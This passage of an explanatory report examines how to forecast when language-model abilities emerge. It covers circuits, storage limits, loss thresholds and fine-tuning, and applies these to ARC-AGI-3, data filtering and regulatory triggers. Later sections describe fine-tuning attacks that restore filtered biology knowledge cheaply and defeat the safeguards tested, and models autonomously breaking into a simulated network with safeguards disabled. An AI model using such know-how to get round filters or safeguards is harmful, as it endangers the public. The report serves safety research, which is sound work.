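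The same separation appears in Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of real data with up to four passes through its layers. On MMLU it scored 41 percent when stopped after one pass, 60 percent after two and 67 percent after four. A version trained to reason before answering scored 2 percent on a set of olympiad-level problems with one pass, 60 percent with two and 72 percent with four. In both tests, the stored parameters stayed the same as the number of passes changed. Some of the gain arises because the model has learned to rely on later passes, so stopping early lowers its scores. But the extra passes helped much more in the MMLU subjects that depend on reasoning than in those that depend on knowledge, which stopping early would not explain by itself.

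Zhu and colleagues offer two conjectures about why looping helps. The first is that sharing layers reduces the number of possible solutions that training has to search, so a repeated procedure may be easier to find, which fits the circuit account. The second is that looping lets a model return to the same stored facts on every pass. In an ordinary model, a later layer working on the second step of a question can't use a fact stored in an early layer unless the later layer also holds a copy. If ordinary models do keep such copies, reasoning over several facts would take up more storage than the facts themselves, and part of the advantage of looping would come from needing fewer copies.

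## Which accounts predict best when a behaviour will appear?

The circuit account has produced the most precise forecasts of when a behaviour will appear, but only for one simple skill in small models. Storage forecasts extend to much larger models, but they predict how much a model will retain, not when it will acquire a new skill. Researchers have also tried to forecast more complex abilities from a model's loss or from how it responds to extra training. These methods work only over a short range and don't depend on any particular explanation of the threshold.

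A fair test of a forecasting method also needs cases in which the behaviour never appears, because a method that always predicts the behaviour would be right whenever it does appear.

### A storage forecast for larger models

Morris and colleagues used storage capacity to predict how easily an outsider can tell whether a passage was in a model's training data. Their test, called membership inference, guesses yes if the model's loss on the passage is below a chosen cut-off. It works when a model has memorized its training examples and fails when it had too many to memorize. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and they predict it with

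score = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(33.14 × (0.034 − n/P))]

where n is the number of 64-token training sequences, P is the number of parameters, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Smith's formula. The published formula has the ratio upside down and two constants swapped, but this version reproduces the paper's predictions.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the formula gives a score of 0.55 when the model has about 33 bits of capacity for each sequence, 0.75 when it has 73, and 0.95 when it has 297. If each token carries about five bits, a sequence contains about 320 bits, so a model that scores 0.95 has enough capacity to store nearly all the information in each sequence.

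The fitted models had up to about 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues then chose amounts of text that should produce these three scores in two larger models.

| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

They describe the predictions as generally within 0.015 of the true score, but only two of the six are that close. The largest misses are in the middle row, where the curve is steepest. On the fitted curve, a score of 0.657 takes 41 percent more text than the smaller model had, and 0.711 takes 17 percent more than the larger one had. That is a fairly small error for a model almost 80 times larger than those used for the fit.

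Developers now train models on 100 or more tokens per parameter. At that ratio the formula predicts a score of 0.5, which means the test should fail on an average passage. Morris and colleagues cite several studies in which such attacks on large models did fail.

This is good evidence that capacity limits what a model remembers about its examples, but it does not predict a sharp threshold. The score rises gradually, from 0.55 to 0.95 over a ninefold increase in parameters per sequence.

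Li's estimates of model size from factual recall are about as accurate, but Li fitted data from existing models, as did Jiang and colleagues. Li's finding that recall at a fixed model size hardly improved over time is closer to a real test, because the storage account could have failed it. Gu's exponent for threshold frequency, which came out close to the predicted value, is also closer to a real test. None of this work predicts when a skill such as addition will appear, because we don't know how many bits the skill takes to store.

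### A forecast from part of a circuit

Induction relies on two attention heads. One in an earlier layer attends to the preceding token, and one in a later layer finds the token to copy. Howe tested whether the appearance of the earlier-layer head predicts when the model will be able to perform induction.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer models trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted it as a warning signal when the early head's attention to the preceding token passed a fixed level, and compared this signal with two others.

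| Signal | How well it ranked the runs by arrival time (1 = perfectly) | Typical notice |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| First slight gains in copying | −0.03 | None useful |

Howe chose the loss threshold after seeing the results, so that it would perform as well as possible. The threshold ranked the runs well because the loss drops when the skill appears, but in at least one run the loss crossed it 25 steps too late. If Howe had compared only the rankings, as originally planned, the two rules would have looked equally good.

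The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a guess of step 6,500 for every run would have been off by at most 900 steps. Howe's forecasts gave a much narrower range of about 300 steps, and the skill appeared within that range in all 15 runs held back for testing.

Two blind tests followed, with the rule fixed in advance. In wider models trained on text with less repetition, the skill appeared within the predicted range in all ten runs. In a new artificial language, it did so in nine of ten. Each test also included three runs in which induction could not develop, and the rule produced no false alarms in any of them.

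Howe then designed a "trap" language in which information about the preceding token helps a model even when nothing repeats. The early head formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A circuit's first component may form because it is useful for something else. A stricter rule, which also required some improvement in copying at the same time, gave no false alarms. In ordinary runs in the same language, the stricter rule ranked the arrival times perfectly and gave 1,900 steps of notice.

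The gap of 975 steps between the alarm and the skill's appearance also depended on the speed of training. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came 84 percent of the way to the skill's appearance. Howe turned this into a new rule, which predicts that the skill will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. The rule held in all five runs of a third blind test, but its range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,000, it predicts that the skill will appear anywhere from step 5,550 to step 6,800.

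All 30 models in the main experiment eventually learned the skill. In the runs that failed, Howe had removed the repeated text or used a single layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the rule could identify a run that fails by chance, as some do when only the seed differs.

Results from larger public models are consistent with the circuit explanation but don't test the forecasts. In three model families, the early head formed before induction. Howe examined five sets of Pythia models, with only one run of each, and all five acquired the skill after about 2.1 billion tokens. *The Kinetics of Training* predicted differences between models more successfully.

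Both methods depend on knowing the circuit. In separate experiments on delayed generalization, Howe also tried a signal that didn't require knowing it. The signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test because it was largely detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

### Loss as a common scale

A forecaster who doesn't know the circuit can look for the loss at which an ability appears, then use scaling laws to estimate when a future model will reach that loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found such thresholds in models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. All three stayed near chance on MMLU, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and two Chinese tests until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Scores on eight other tasks improved from the start.

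The 32-billion-parameter model had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest one, but it began to score above chance at the same loss. A lack of total storage therefore can't explain why it scored at chance before that point. The researchers could identify the threshold only after a model had crossed it, so the result was not a forecast.

*Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) reported a more optimistic result, that several apparently emergent abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves and can be predicted from small models. Later evidence is mixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. They also stress that equal loss implies equal ability only when the training data stay the same. A developer who changes the data can't assume that the threshold will stay at a loss of 2.2.

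In their own experiments, they extrapolated the loss itself, fitting scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and testing the laws on one with 268 million. The results depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible, but with 256, the law predicted the larger model's loss accurately.

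Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9 percent of the settings tried at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A poorly tuned small model might therefore lack an ability that a well-tuned one of the same size would have, and researchers could mistake the effect of poor tuning for a size threshold.

Extrapolating much further is unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, which one they predicted would eventually perform better depended on whether they assumed both had the same lowest achievable loss. They recommend using small experiments to improve a model's design, but say these experiments have limited power to predict large-scale outcomes when the data change.

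### Bringing the threshold forward

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, can make an ability appear in a weaker model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast thresholds that no prompted model in their fit had clearly crossed. The more examples they used, the earlier the ability appeared, in models with a higher loss. They described the shift as

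threshold loss = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict what an ordinary prompted model would do, they extended the curve down to the few examples a prompt contains.

They fitted the curve to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. A nat, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The forecasts worked for thresholds that took up to 4.3 times as much training computation as the models used to predict them for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

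An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2 percent. They expected the threshold at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times as many. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. The errors on the four known tasks were often smaller than 0.1 nats.

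The APPS forecast remains untested, because a fair test needs a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2. Larger models had already succeeded on all four tested tasks, so the study can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues also say that their forecasts reach less far ahead than OpenAI's, which used models with a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI could forecast that far because the ability had already begun to improve.

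### Is the skill already there?

Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a skill it already has. *Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, distinguishes the two by how much information the model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, set out the theory. They define

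excess description length = total loss on the training examples, each measured before the model learns from it − n × final loss on new examples

where n is the number of training examples.

Suppose two models start at chance on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per question. Both train on 1,000 questions and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits on new ones. The first model stays at chance for five questions and then drops straight to 0.1. Its total loss is 104.5 bits, an excess of 4.5 over the 100 bits it would have lost at its final rate. The second improves steadily, so its average loss is 0.55 bits and its excess is 450 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably only needed to learn what the task was.

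Excess description length averages zero when answers are random, because memorizing them doesn't help with new questions. It therefore leaves out the memorization that Morris's random-string experiments measure.

*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits of information, often from a single example, can unlock much of its maximum performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. This pattern held across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

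This complicates any forecast based on prompted scores. Two models that both score zero may differ in whether they can use a skill with help, and a threshold may mark the point at which a model starts to use it without help. A forecaster who measured the excess in a weak model could at least tell which kind of threshold to expect.

The examples a model learns from can also create a threshold. Donoway and colleagues consider a task that a model can do only after seeing an example of every concept involved. If there are 100 concepts and each example shows one at random, the model would need about 519 examples on average to see them all, so it would improve late even with plenty of storage.

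The excess depends on how hard a skill is to learn with a particular training method, so it doesn't measure how many bits the skill takes up in the model. In Baherwani's linear-map task, naming the three relevant inputs for one output takes about nine bits, but a model that guessed on 10,000 examples before finding them would have an excess of about 10,000 bits. The excess therefore can't supply the missing number for the storage account.

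*Bits That Count* makes one prediction based on storage. It estimates how much information a set of trainable parameters can absorb, and uses that estimate to predict when small adapters such as LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

### The forecasts side by side

| What was predicted | Axis | How far ahead | Error | Cases where nothing appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership-inference score (Morris and colleagues) | Model size and amount of text | Models about 6 and 80 times larger | 0.004 to 0.093 | Two cases close to guessing |
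| Model size from factual recall (Li) | Model size | Left-out models, mostly within the fitted range | Typically a factor of 1.48 | None |
| Arrival of induction (Howe) | Training time | About 975 steps, or 15 percent of the time to arrival | Within a 300-step range in 15 of 15 runs | 33 runs, including a trap that defeated the simple rule |
| Loss at which four tests leave chance (*Understanding Emergent Abilities*) | Loss | Observed afterwards | No forecast | Models above the threshold stayed near chance |
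| Loss at which four tasks leave chance (Snell and colleagues) | Loss | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Less than 0.1 nats | None |
| Success on APPS (Snell and colleagues) | Model size | 4.6 times the parameters | Untested | None |
| Loss of a larger model (Lourie and colleagues) | Model size and amount of text | 8 times the parameters | Small with 256 settings per size | Predicts loss only |

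The forecasts in the table can't be ranked against each other because they predict different things. Only Howe compared rival signals on the same runs, and in those runs the circuit clearly predicted the behaviour earlier than the loss did. For facts and memorized text, storage is the more useful predictor because it applies to models that nobody has trained yet. For complex skills, fine-tuning has predicted best so far, but it has been tested on few tasks and no negative cases.

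### What could anyone have said about ARC-AGI-3?

These methods give little help with an unfamiliar ability, as a rapid improvement in 2026 shows. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that acquired knowledge would help little. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

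These are results for OpenAI's models on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3 |

The first score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the second from The Decoder, and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes ARC Prize for the last score.

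The storage account could have predicted very little here. The ARC-AGI-3 games require few stored facts, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to be good at learning new games. The scores also changed greatly without any change in the parameters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol a setup that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a similar setup, but only 17.5 percent on the standard setup with little reasoning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent.

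Some models that developers offer as smaller versions still did badly. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 percent in October and Inkling 2 Small at 2.6 percent in November, though Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test. The low scores may reflect a threshold in size, but these models also differ from the larger ones in training.

The circuit account would have needed access to copies of the models saved during training and a known early component to watch for. Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor of this kind.

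The scoring account does better in hindsight. If a score follows an S-shaped curve, the odds of success (the score divided by the gap between it and 100 percent) should grow by the same factor at each equal step. The odds grew about 20-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 20-fold increase gives about 62 percent, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra scored. But a further 20-fold increase would have taken the next model to 97 percent, and it reached only 70.3 percent on the same setup. A forecaster would also have had to assume that successive releases were equal steps, and the official setup may have changed between July and September.

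The improvement looked no more gradual on a finer measure, the number of actions a player takes. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

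Checking whether the model already had the skill gave the most useful warning. By July, OpenAI had changed the setup and shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could do much more than its official score suggested. The new settings involved no training, so excess description length does not apply directly, but they too revealed an ability that the standard test had missed. They did not indicate how well the next model would do.

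*ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI systems reason well only in domains that their training has covered and that provide exact feedback. If so, unfamiliar games should have remained difficult for longer. The claim could still be right if developers trained their models on large numbers of similar games, as the designers suspect happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. In that case, the models needed knowledge from training about how to approach a new game, which is much harder to measure in bits than a list of birth dates.

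## What do storage limits tell us about dangerous capabilities?

A developer can estimate a new model's average loss before training it, but can't predict which harmful abilities it will have. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argues that predictable overall progress encourages companies to build more capable models quickly, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen after release.

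The timing of new abilities matters most when a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took roughly this view of Anthropic's models in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that, as of July, the models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. It attributed this mainly to their limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will no longer hold once models gain the missing abilities, and METR was not confident that the Risk Report's methods would detect a higher risk.

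How well storage limits can predict when a dangerous ability will appear depends on what the ability requires. Doing serious harm with biology or computers may take rare facts, the skill to use them, and access to tools such as a search engine. The storage account predicts that a model will store a rare fact once the model is large enough, and that the size required depends on how often the fact appears in the training text. It also predicts thresholds for skills, but locating them requires knowing how many bits a skill takes up. Tools can make storage limits irrelevant, because a model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up.

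### What a small model's zero can hide

A model that fails every question on a test of hazardous knowledge may be too small to have stored the answers. In Li's test, the smaller Llama models were too small to store the more obscure facts.

Tests on small models may not show whether a precaution works. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. Even when trained on all the text, their smaller models did too badly on medical exams for a useful comparison, so they could use the exams only at their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters.

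A developer could learn more by testing a small model on harmless facts from the same field. It could search its training text to find the model's threshold frequency, which is how often a fact must appear for the model to know it, and then use Gu's exponents to estimate which rarer facts a larger model would know. If the hazardous facts are 100 times rarer than the threshold for a 7-billion-parameter model, a model would need 36 to 54 times as many parameters to learn them, or about 250 to 380 billion. If a task requires several hazardous facts, the model must be large enough to learn the rarest one.

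By the same arithmetic, a developer might keep a model from learning a fact by deleting most mentions of it from the training data, which may push the fact below the model's threshold frequency. If a filter misses a tenth of the mentions, a model must be about six or seven times larger to learn the fact. If the filter misses one in a hundred, the model must be 36 to 54 times larger. A large enough model would therefore still learn the fact unless the filter removed every mention.

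### Removing hazardous biology from training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on biology text by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a short final stage. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored about half of them. This two-step filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

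The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They trained the unfiltered model until it got about half of the questions right. But they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the original exam is a poor measure of knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a version in which a model judges each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on general tests did not fall.

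The experiment shows that filtering works at this size, but it doesn't test the storage account, since almost any theory predicts that a model will lack knowledge that was missing from its training data. These models also weren't short of storage. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked the filter with a collection of threat-related papers containing about 150 million tokens. At three bits per token, the collection would fill only about 3 percent of the capacity of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that stores two bits per parameter.

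Experiments on models of several sizes are more informative. If small models can't store rare facts anyway, filtering should make little difference to them and a larger difference to bigger models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of English. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and the predicted pattern appeared on one of the tests.

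The test measured how well models' rankings of mutations by their effects correlated with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, filtering made no significant difference in models with up to 150 million parameters, but it lowered the correlation by 0.07 at 650 million and by 0.12 at 3 billion. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

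Filtering hurt models of every size on a simpler test, predicting the hidden parts of viral proteins, though it hurt larger models more. The threshold in the first test therefore does not hold generally. Each model was also trained only once, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect.

Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed only the words and phrases, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation.

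The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the thirtyfold one. Rathi and Radford scaled up the training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A thirtyfold reduction in computation therefore corresponds to a model with about 330 million parameters, well within the range they trained. A 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to about 21 million parameters, smaller than any of their models, so the figure seems to rely on extending a fitted line.

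*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The data included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

This trend only partly fits the storage account. If a filter misses a fixed share of the mentions of every fact, a filtered model should know about as much as an unfiltered one that is smaller by a fixed factor. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the factor grew with model size. Their filter may have missed mostly fragments that did not state a complete fact. They also measured loss on medical text, which depends on more than recalling facts.

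A model can still piece together knowledge from the fragments a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recount that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model picked up some basic French because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. The largest leading models have hundreds of times as many parameters as any model in these experiments. According to the storage account, a model that large could learn some of the facts that a leaky filter keeps from a 5-billion-parameter model. The trend so far points the other way, but it covers too small a range of model sizes to rule this out.

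### Putting the knowledge back

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable text and hardware can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind by training their filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by other methods, which attackers can usually defeat within a few hundred steps.

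But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step attack would cost less than $100 in computation. For their own largest protein model, restoring what the filter had removed cost between $47 and $79. The cost was higher for larger models, so it might become an obstacle at much larger sizes.

The storage account helps explain why filtering gives limited protection here. An attacker can train on only the missing material, so no other text competes with it for storage. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, this training raised the loss on non-viral proteins by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats and lowered the loss on viral proteins by more than ten times as much.

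Finding the text may be the harder part of an attack. The WMDP exams and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble. But most viral protein sequences are already public. Filtering should therefore protect best against knowledge that is scarce both in the training data and outside it.

Roland and colleagues store sensitive knowledge in removable modules that they add to a model, training each one mainly on a single subject. A developer can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version without, for example, the virology module. Removing a module reduced the targeted abilities about as much as filtering the training data did.

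### Documents and search tools

A model can use a fact it has never stored if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 threat-related questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An abstract contains perhaps a thousand bits of information, which is negligible compared with what the model stores, but those bits include the answer.

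A different safeguard, circuit breaking, did limit what models could do with the abstracts. It trains a model so that text on a chosen subject disrupts its internal processing. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can use search engines themselves, so a model that only repeats what it finds may add little danger. Their experiment can't show whether a more capable model would add more danger, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading the abstract. Drawing a conclusion from many technical papers is a skill, and filtering out facts may do little to prevent a model from learning it.

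Companies that keep their models on their own servers could use this gap. They could train a model without the hazardous text, store that text in a database, and let the model access it only for approved users.

### A simulated network falls

Recent hacking tests show how quickly a dangerous skill can arrive. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had planted a way into its earlier simulations, but not into this one.

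Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had turned off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

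No storage figure could have predicted when this would happen. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of these models, and exact sizes would not have been enough, because nobody knows how many bits a model needs to be good at breaking into networks. A model at the low end of Li's size estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 could still hold about 3 trillion bits, so a shortage of total storage is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. The later drop in time and cost from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 could have come from more parameters, better training or something else, and outsiders can't tell which.

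Part of the jump comes from how the test is scored. A break-in requires many successful steps, and the test counts only the final result, so a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate.

One of the institute's easier networks takes 32 steps. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed that network in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. If every step were equally likely to succeed and one failure ended the run, raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would have been enough to double the overall success rate. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

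A test of many separate problems showed a smaller jump between the OpenAI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges that the security company built from real systems and grouped by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The earlier model therefore already had a good part of the skill, although its results on the institute's network did not show it.

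Scoring may not explain the whole jump, though. Constantin reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulations. If this ability to investigate was new, the jump may reflect a real threshold as well as a strict test. Precursor forecasts like Howe's could not have helped, because nobody has identified a circuit for this skill. Measuring how much help GPT-5.6 Sol needed to succeed might have been more useful. *Bits That Count* did this for simpler tasks.

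Even specialists who measure a skill directly can be wrong about the next model. The institute took five months to design, build and secure the network, and the first Astra models it tested broke in. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

### What should trigger extra precautions?

Laws and company policies need a measurable point at which stricter rules begin, and laws mostly use training computation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Parameter count has a smaller role. The AI Act lists it among several factors the European Commission can consider when deciding whether to apply the stricter rules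 to a particular model.

Companies rely more on measured ability. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make weapons of mass destruction.

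The evidence suggests that total parameter count is a better guide than computation to whether a model knows rare facts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after 4.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion reaches it after 167 trillion. The law treats these models alike, but the larger one has 40 times the storage and, by Gu's exponents, should know facts that are 70 to 114 times rarer. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token has about ten times the storage of an ordinary model trained with the same computation on the same amount of text.

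A trigger for factual knowledge should also depend on the training text, because a small specialized model can store more facts about a narrow subject than a large general one. Maiwald's largest protein model took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly 1/1,800 of the European limit. It would also have fallen well below the limit of 10²³ that a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

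For skills, measured ability is the better trigger. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's results later supported that judgement. But the warning came only after OpenAI had built the model, whereas a company can know the planned computation or parameter count before training begins. These quantities are useful for deciding when to test, though they can't predict the results.

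Anthropic's October 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective computation of the last assessed model, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Six months now looks too long, because the share of successful runs on the institute's network rose from 0% to 100% between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

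Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that common methods of estimating general ability from many tests mostly measured model size. A trigger based on an average of many exams could therefore amount to a limit on size. A test of the dangerous skill itself, with partial results as well as a final score, would measure the danger better.

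For abilities that depend on tools, evaluators need to test the model with the documents and software that users could give it. They also need to repeat the tests when a company adds a tool, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. Developers who publish their parameters can't repeat the tests in time, because they don't control what others add. So their tests before release would have to include both supplied documents and further training, the combination that defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried.
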